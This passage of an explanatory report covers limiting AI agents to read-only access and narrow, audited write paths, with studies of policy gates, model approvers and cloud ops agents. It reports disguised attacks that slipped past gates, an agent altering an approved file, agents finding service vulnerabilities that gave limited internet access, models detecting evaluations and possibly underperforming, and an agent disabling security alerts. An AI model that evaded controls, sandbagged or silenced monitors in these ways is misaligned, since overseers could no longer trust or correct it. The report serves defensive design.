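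To carry out the pause, the executor obtains a credential that lasts one minute and permits only a pause of job 20418. It sends the command and then reads the job's status, because a scheduler can accept a command without the job stopping. If the job is still running a minute later, the executor alerts the engineer. If the connection drops, the executor may be unable to tell whether the command arrived. Zhou and Zhang warn that retrying an operation whose outcome is unknown can repeat it. Pausing a job twice does no harm, but repeating a request to open a ticket would create a second ticket, so an executor should check the outcome before it retries.

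The executor then records the request, the result of each check, any approver, the scheduler's reply and the time. It records refusals too.

The credential expires after a minute, and the whole exception expires after 90 days. The pause should last until a person resumes the job, because if it expired, a faulty job would resume with nobody watching.

The executor has more permission than the agent that instructs it. Ji and colleagues analyse this risk in multi-agent systems as the "confused deputy" problem, in which a less privileged component gets a more privileged one to act for it. The executor can check whether a request is within its limits, but not whether job 20418 is misbehaving. The limits therefore have to keep the harm from a wrong request tolerable. If all 30 pauses allowed in a day were mistakes, they would cost about 15,000 dollars, using the earlier estimate of 500 dollars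 for each false stop.

### The limits and the failures they address

| Limit | In the example | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed destination | The executor contacts only the scheduler | A request reaches a system that nobody considered |
| Fixed operation | Pause only, with no resuming or deleting | The agent uses a permission for something more drastic |
| Structured fields | Two numbers, and two words from fixed lists | Free text carries private data out, or instructions to the next reader |
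| Size and rate caps | 200 bytes a request, 10 pauses an hour, 30 a day | The agent repeats one mistake many times |
| Short-lived credential | Valid for one minute | Somebody copies the credential and uses it later |
| Single-use approval tied to the exact action | The engineer's approval covers one pause of one job | The agent changes the request after approval, or reuses the approval |
| Automatic expiry | The path closes after 90 days | The path outlives its purpose because nobody remembers it |
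| A log the agent can't edit | The log is on a server to which the agent can't write | A mistaken or misled agent hides what it did |

Structured fields matter because a fixed sequence of steps doesn't protect the text that passes through it. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an agent that summarises a company report from the web and emails the summary to the chief executive. If an attacker has edited the report, the agent can follow its plan exactly and still send the attacker's text. A free-text "reason" field would create the same problem for the engineer who reads the request.

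Fixed fields also limit how much information the agent can leak. With eight reason codes, 1,000 running jobs and 1,000 log entries per job, the agent can send 8 million different requests, so each request carries at most about 23 bits. The earlier figure for 200 characters of free text was 1,200 bits.

### A test of the four-role design

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a fuller version of this design, for an agent that may run many kinds of command on a Windows machine. The design divides the work among four roles. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate with 17 fixed rules then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor checks the approval again and runs the action, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The agent can't modify the gate, its rules or the log.

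The test set has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 faults such as a missing rule file. Jing finalized the cases before testing any version of the system, then compared eight versions, four of which are shown in the table. The table's attack figures cover the 117 disguised operations that could run.

| Version | Disguised attacks that got through | Ordinary tasks refused |
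|---|---|---|
| No protection | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that matches the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

These figures are pessimistic in that Jing counts an action as permitted when the gate asks for a person's decision, on the assumption that the agent may answer the question itself.

Separating the roles still let through almost a third of the disguised attacks, and the sandbox stopped most of the rest. An operator should therefore keep the network and system controls around the agent even when using an executor. The bottom row comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran 94 attacks against the real one. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect, including one that deleted a file outside the workspace. This rate is close to the simulated one partly by luck, because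 the five attacks that worked were not the ones the simulation had predicted.

The gate allowed writes in places where the sandbox blocked them, so the agent got approval for ordinary tasks and then failed at them. An operator can avoid this by testing every operation the rules permit.

The study strongly supports tying approval to the exact action. Jing's first version approved a description of the action without checking the file that the executor would run, so the agent could change the file after approval. In a live test, two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. Jing then had the gate calculate a digest, a short code that changes if any byte of the file changes, and had the executor calculate it again before running anything. After that, none of the seven attempts worked. Adding the executor's check raised the share of misused-approval cases blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Another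 version let the agent reuse an old approval, and making each approval single-use raised the share of reuse cases blocked from 77.8% to 100%. The pause path can use the same method, with a digest of the four fields.

Logging failed less obviously, by losing records when several programs wrote to the log at once. The loss was 9.66% with two programs and 31.32% with eight. Making the programs take turns eliminated the loss but made each write about 4.5 times slower. A log that the agent can't edit may still be incomplete, so the operator should compare the number of pauses in the log with the scheduler's count.

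Jing wrote both the system and the attacks and ran them on one machine, so an attacker who studied the system might do better. The pause path is also much easier to defend, because most of the attacks relied on the many ways of writing the same command, and an executor that accepts only "pause" leaves no command to disguise. But a version of Jing's system that accepted only structured requests still let through four of 18 attacks. Eighteen attacks are too few to compare this version with the others, but the result suggests that structured fields are not enough on their own.

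### A model as approver

Jing also tested whether a model could do the gate's job. Jing told Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require explicit approval for anything dangerous, then had each model judge 150 of the cases five times. Together they let through 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. These figures also count a request for confirmation as permission, and some models asked often, so they overstate the risk where a person is available to answer. Even on ordinary tasks, Claude Opus 5 asked for confirmation in 28.0% of its judgements and DeepSeek in 62.7%.

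The models were also inconsistent. The five runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model, even though Jing had set the models to vary as little as possible. The rule gate always returns the same result for the same request under the same rules.

An operator therefore can't rely on having once seen a model refuse a bad request. An agent that keeps trying may also get a different answer. Suppose a model approves a certain bad request one time in five, independently each time. If the agent submits it five times, the chance of at least one approval is

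1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

The executor should store each refusal, return it again if the agent repeats the request, and alert someone if the agent keeps repeating it.

A model is safer as an extra check that can refuse a request but can't permit one. The request then has to pass both the rules and the model, so the model can only narrow the path. This check suits a path for opening tickets, where a wrong refusal does little harm, but is a poor fit for the pause path, where a wrong refusal leaves a misbehaving job running. Jing proposes combining fixed rules with a model's judgement but didn't test this.

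### Who should write the limits

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether the people who use an agent set good limits for it. The 113 participants were in the United States and didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

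Participants worked under one of three designs. Thirty-four people approved or refused every action. Another 44 decided only on the ten actions that a model had not allowed automatically, which included all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

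The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 59.6% for those who decided on every action and 53.9% for those who had the model's help. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between 40% and 59.6% remained statistically reliable. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

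The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask".

Some participants may have welcomed the help. All 31 rule-writers who were asked approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would consider good service. But participants also approved 24 of the 56 requests to do something they had earlier said the assistant should never do.

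The study is limited because nothing real was at stake and its categories were broad. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, although the original sample gave a similar result.

The people who run the affected system, in this example the scheduler team, are better placed to write the limits for a write path because they know what each operation does and can decide in advance. This goes beyond the study, which tested neither specialists nor narrow rules. The results give a good reason to use "ask" rules sparingly, since people readily approve requests when asked in the moment. The pause path has only one such rule, for requests above the cap. Yan also suggests turning repeated decisions into narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones.

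### Graded permissions in cloud providers' agents

AWS and Microsoft both offer operations agents, which investigate faults in a customer's systems and can repair some of them. Both products separate investigation from repair, but they differ in how much the agent can do without a person.

| Level | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The default, though the agent can open tickets and support cases | "ReadOnly" mode |
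| Repair after approval | An operator approves every change | "Review" mode |
| Repair automatically | Not offered | "Autonomous" mode |

In June 2026, AWS described tools that could open tickets and support cases but couldn't otherwise change a customer's resources. On 25 August, it added the ability to make repairs. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026) tests the feature and quotes AWS's documentation on how it works. The customer gives the agent a role, which only limits the permissions the agent can receive. When an operator approves a change, the agent receives temporary credentials with a second policy that covers only that operation and the resources involved. That policy can include only operations from a list that AWS maintains. Even with approval, the agent refuses some operations, including deletions and changes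 to the limits on its own permissions.

In Takayama's test, the agent added a missing network route after he approved the change. It couldn't restore a missing firewall rule because AWS's list didn't include that operation, even though the role permitted it. A narrow list will sometimes block the correct repair, and a person then has to make the repair.

The ready-made role's policy, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, permits almost every operation on every resource, except in nine groups of services that mostly deal with accounts and identity. A customer that uses this role relies on AWS's exclusions and on the person who approves each change. A customer that wants its own limits should write a narrower role.

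According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, Azure SRE Agent can run any command available in Azure's command-line tool, whereas AWS's list fixes the operation in advance. In Review mode, the agent proposes a repair, such as restarting a web app, and an administrator approves or denies it. But according to Microsoft's *Run modes*, approval covers only changes to Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails and post to Teams, Microsoft's chat service, without approval unless the customer adds other controls. The agent as a whole starts in Review mode, but its incident response plans and scheduled tasks start in Autonomous mode, so a customer has to check each of those separately.

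A customer can also choose between two permission levels, Reader and Privileged. A Reader agent can use an administrator's permissions for a single operation if the administrator agrees. But according to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, even Reader lets the agent close alerts and change monitoring settings across a whole subscription, the unit in which customers organise their Azure resources. Reader is therefore not a read-only role, and it is a poor choice for a monitoring agent because the agent could close the alert about a fault it had misunderstood.

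Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and switch to Autonomous for those they consistently approve. The number of proposals matters more than the number of weeks. If staff approve 20 restarts and all of them are right, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, by the same reasoning as for the earlier test with 300 runs. Approval is also weak evidence that a repair was right, as Yan's participants showed, so a customer should check whether each approved repair fixed the fault before switching.

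### An exception record

The operator should write down each exception so that later reviewers know what it was for. This is a record for the pause path, with illustrative figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop a research-batch job that acts outside its task. At night, staff take about 40 minutes to do this by hand. |
| Owner | The head of the scheduler team, who approved the path on 1 December 2026 and answers for its use |
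| Agent | The research monitor, which otherwise has a read-only role |
| Operation | Pause one running research-batch job, through the executor |
| Limits | Four structured fields; 10 pauses an hour and 30 a day; a new one-minute credential for each pause; requests above the caps go to the on-call engineer |
| Worst outcome | 30 needless pauses in a day, costing about 15,000 dollars if staff resume each job within two hours |
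| Notice | The executor tells the job's owner and the on-call engineer about each pause |
| Log | Every request and refusal, on a server to which the agent can't write; the owner reviews it weekly |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the company changes the monitor's model |
| Evidence for renewal | Justified and needless pauses, minutes saved in each real incident, results of monthly tests, and the reasons for refused requests |

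The monthly tests matter because a stop path may go unused for months and still be worth having. To run one, an engineer starts a harmless job designed to break a rule, then measures how long the monitor takes to pause it. If there have been real incidents, the owner can put the counts of justified and needless pauses into the earlier break-even formula. A path with 20 needless pauses and no justified ones probably needs a better monitor before anyone renews it.

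If a write path expires because its owner forgot to renew it, staff may keep relying on an automatic stop that no longer works. The executor should remind the owner two weeks before the path closes, and tell the on-call engineers when it does.

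## What the restriction costs

The most common drawback of a read-only role is that a research agent fails to retrieve a page it needs. Other drawbacks are out-of-date information, slower responses to incidents, extra work for staff and less informative tests.

### Pages the agent can't read

A research agent limited to GET requests can't log in, accept a site's terms or use a search form that sends a POST. Many sites send a nearly blank page and use scripts in the visitor's browser to fetch the text. A simple fetch tool doesn't run those scripts, so the agent gets almost no text. A full browser does run them, but the restriction blocks any POST requests they use to fetch the text.

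*The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) reports an informal test, run on 13 and 14 September 2026, of which pages Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could read. The travel site Skyscanner returned only a heading and an empty shell, and a small PDF came back as compressed data. Many of the other failures were unrelated to scripts. Anthropic's blocklist excluded Reddit, the BBC and The Economist, CNN's server refused Claude's request, and a check for automated visitors left Booking.com's page blank.

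Saxton also read the robots.txt files of 35 sites. Site owners use these files to tell automated visitors what they may fetch. Eleven sites blocked the bot that fetches pages for Claude's users, and another four had a blanket rule for all bots.

These tests were small. Saxton picked the sites by hand, looked only at Claude and calls the results a snapshot. The tests are also weak evidence about read-only access, because an agent with full write permission would have run into the same blocklist, refusals and checks. An operator who attributes every missing page to the read-only role will overestimate how much the role limits the agent.

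Even when a page got through, Claude usually didn't read it. A separate model call read the page and gave Claude an answer, which loses information, according to Anthropic's documentation. Saxton thinks this is partly a security measure, since it keeps untrusted text away from the model that can use tools. To catch errors, Saxton suggests requiring the agent to give an exact quotation for every figure and using a few lines of code to check that the quotation appears in the saved page. A read-only agent can do both inside its workspace.

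Missing pages can also lead an agent to overstep. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns companies testing its models that an agent often looks for other ways to complete a challenge when its target is offline or the task is impossible. According to Search Engine Journal, many of the cases Anthropic reported in October began with unclear or impossible tasks. An operator who blocks a source should therefore tell the agent that "I couldn't get this page" is an acceptable answer.

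### Old and missing pages in an offline copy

A crawler that builds an offline copy meets refusals too, so some sites will be missing from the copy. The pages it does contain go out of date at a rate that depends on how often they change and how often the crawler returns. Suppose a page changes at random, once every *m* days on average, and the crawler visits every *T* days. If the agent is equally likely to read the page at any time between visits, the chance that the stored version is out of date is

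1 − (*m* ÷ *T*) × (1 − *e*^(−*T*/*m*)).

| How often the page changes, on average | Daily crawl | Weekly crawl | Monthly crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 days | 15% | 61% | 90% |
| Every 30 days | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| Once a year | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

A monthly crawl is good enough for technical documentation that changes once a year, but even a daily crawl may not be enough for prices that change every few days. The formula counts any change to the page, including a new footer, so the fact the agent wants will be wrong less often than the table's figures imply. The formula doesn't cover pages that are too new to be in the copy, which matter most for questions about recent events.

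The operator can reduce the harm by having the search tool show the date each page was stored. The agent can then report how old its copy is, and a person can check the live page if the age matters.

### Delay when a monitor can only report

For a monitoring agent, the main drawback is delay, as when OpenAI took hours to stop a run by hand in September. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a faster method that OpenAI has since built, a central service called Control Room, which it announced on 9 November. Every research job has an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing any output for that job. To stop a job, a monitor sends its ID to Control Room. Within 35 seconds, the model can no longer produce output for that job, and the stop doesn't depend on the job's own code.

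Control Room resembles the executor described earlier, because the monitor can request a stop without controlling the machines that run the job. It doesn't speed up the decision to stop. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes before they are expected to pause the activity. If nobody acts sooner, a job could run for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. Control Room also can't prevent a model from attempting something risky, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

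OpenAI designed the system so that no research job gets model output if Control Room is unavailable. This is the safer way to fail, but one fault could halt all the research that depends on Control Room.

### Reviewers' time and attention

Suppose a company's staff review 40 write requests a day, at two minutes each, and one request in 200 is bad. Over 20 working days, they spend almost 27 hours on reviews and see four bad requests. If they approve two thirds of the bad ones, as the rule-writers in Yan's study did when asked, they stop one or two a month. They spend about 20 hours reviewing for each bad request they stop.

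The figures are illustrative, but Anthropic has described a similar problem in its own training. Automated monitors check the environments in which its models practise tasks, and people decide what to do about flagged environments. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for roughly a month and in that time flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

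Those reviewers were judging training environments, not an agent's write requests, and Anthropic doesn't say how many mistakes they made or whether inattention caused them. The company is responding by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make its monitors more precise. A similar response would still suit an operator, who could send people fewer write requests and require a reason for each approval.

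### Upkeep of allowlists and exceptions

Someone has to update an allowlist whenever the agent's task changes. In September, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer explained on X why the company couldn't simply disconnect its models from the internet. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report, the engineer said that training requires many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments that use them.

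Exceptions can become expensive, as OpenAI found after the attack on Hugging Face. It paused research-cluster work that could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It then restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. Help Net Security reported in August that a significant number of workloads were still waiting for upgrades to their environments. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

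Anthropic also temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused work on most new features. Blocking outbound traffic by default was only one part of that effort, so network restrictions alone would have required far fewer engineers.

The restriction will burden most operators much less than it did either company. A monitoring agent that contacts one log server needs an allowlist with one entry, which may not change for a year. A research agent's list needs more attention because each new question may lead to an unlisted site. If staff add several sites a week, an offline copy or a carefully built fetch tool may be easier to maintain.

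### What tests on stored pages can miss

Tests on stored pages may not show how an agent will behave on live ones. A stored site may not respond to a form as the real site would, and its links may lead to pages that nobody saved. A capable model may detect such differences, infer that it is being tested, and behave differently as a result.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* contains some evidence that models behave differently in tests and in real use. Unexpectedly, models prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so a test can make an agent look less careful than it is. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so an offline test may help an operator choose between two models even if it can't predict how often either will overstep.

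The error can also go in the opposite direction. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's finding that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. Anthropic thinks this may happen more often than researchers can detect, and that a model could deliberately underperform to improve its chances of release or to face less monitoring. Using a second model to simulate the live site doesn't remove the problem, because inconsistencies in its replies can also reveal that the environment is artificial.

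An offline test may also lack a published score to compare with. Search Engine Journal notes that the public web-search benchmarks developers use to compare models run on the live internet by default. Anthropic dropped some public evaluations when it ended live access, and offline versions of the others measure something slightly different.

Blocking writes during a test also hides some of what the operator needs to learn, since an agent that can't write makes no changes no matter what it tries. Counting refused requests recovers some of this information. An operator who needs to know how an agent handles a live form can build one on their own server.

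### Anthropic and OpenAI end live access

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both imposed stricter limits than read-only access. On 9 October, Anthropic announced that it had ended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An earlier cutoff had covered only some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations, but Anthropic had since found the false police tip and the other cases described above, some of them on US government agency sites.

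Anthropic will not restore access until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch such behaviour. In its tests, the new measures blocked every reported case. This is encouraging but only weak evidence of reliability, because measures that stop known cases may miss new ones. Anthropic has also not said how reliable the measures must be.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it will train its frontier models, its most advanced, without internet access. Business Standard quotes the company as citing the current state of alignment research, monitoring systems and the security of internet infrastructure. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, OpenAI now holds that it must always be able to prevent a frontier model from gaining unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet.

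ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI statement that the offline copy was already in use on 20 September, when a model in training got round the restriction. OpenAI then paused frontier training, strengthened its defences and resumed on 1 October.

The offline copy lets models practise browsing, searching and using applications without accessing real sites. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". The company plans to continue this way until improvements in its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but hasn't said what those improvements would be.

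Some connections remain even without live access. OpenAI had kept a few for metrics, logging and authentication. When it told its agents to look for weaknesses, they found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, which gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI said they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. It has since fixed software, tightened network restrictions and informed the vendors.

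OpenAI has kept the restriction since then. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, confirms that frontier training has no live internet access. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced any change to its cutoff.

Neither decision covers the products customers use. Anthropic's report announced no changes to those products' web access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. OpenAI relies more on isolation at that stage, and more on alignment and system-level controls after deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI employees can let models use the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

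Testing is also more likely than ordinary work to produce bad behaviour. Anthropic notes that cybersecurity evaluations reward persistence in getting past obstacles, and that companies run them many thousands of times. If an agent makes a harmful write in one run in 10,000, an evaluation with 10,000 independent runs has about a 63% chance of producing at least one. An employee who gives the agent five tasks each working day would see one about every eight years, but a company with 2,000 such employees would average one a day.

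### Three positions on live access

One position is to cut live access altogether, and the evidence for it is strongest for unreleased models and models running with reduced safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both had incidents on real sites during testing or training, and both have found ways to do much of that work offline. Using an offline copy also protects outside sites from behaviour that nobody has thought to prohibit.

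The objection to isolation is that it imposes a heavy burden and may still be incomplete. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that separating AI data centres from the internet would effectively require moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. InfoCom reports that he also questioned whether the safety benefits justify the burden for a company acting alone. His argument is strongest against complete separation. OpenAI's policy isolates its models during training without requiring researchers to relocate, but it still proved burdensome.

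A second position is to allow live reading behind several controls, such as a narrow allowlist, a restricted proxy, limited credentials and a monitor. After the security incidents it reported in July, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports Anthropic's view that alignment training alone may not prevent unintended actions, so models also need restricted access and continuous monitoring.

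This position suits ordinary research agents, which keep their access to current pages, and monitoring agents, which need recent logs. But the evidence for it is mostly indirect. The incidents show that single controls fail, which is a good reason to use several but doesn't prove that several are enough. Anthropic's cutoff is some evidence against relying on this approach in evaluations, but it is weaker than it looks because at least one of the October cases, the false police tip, happened before Anthropic strengthened its controls in August.

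The third position is to allow wider access and rely on monitoring. OpenAI lets its employees use models this way, and a monitor can catch problems that no network permission addresses, such as an agent misleading its user about why a task failed. Wider access also avoids most of the missing pages and approval requests. If harmful actions are rare, easy to reverse and quick to detect, the operator may gain more than it loses.

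Monitoring often fails to meet the last of those conditions. Anthropic was slow to discover the false police tip, and OpenAI's monitors underrated some incidents. In another case, a user told one of OpenAI's agents not to send Slack messages, and it disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. A company that relies on monitoring therefore still has to at least prevent the agent from changing the monitor, its alerts or its logs. It also needs someone, or something like Control Room, that can stop the agent quickly at any hour, and many ordinary companies have neither.
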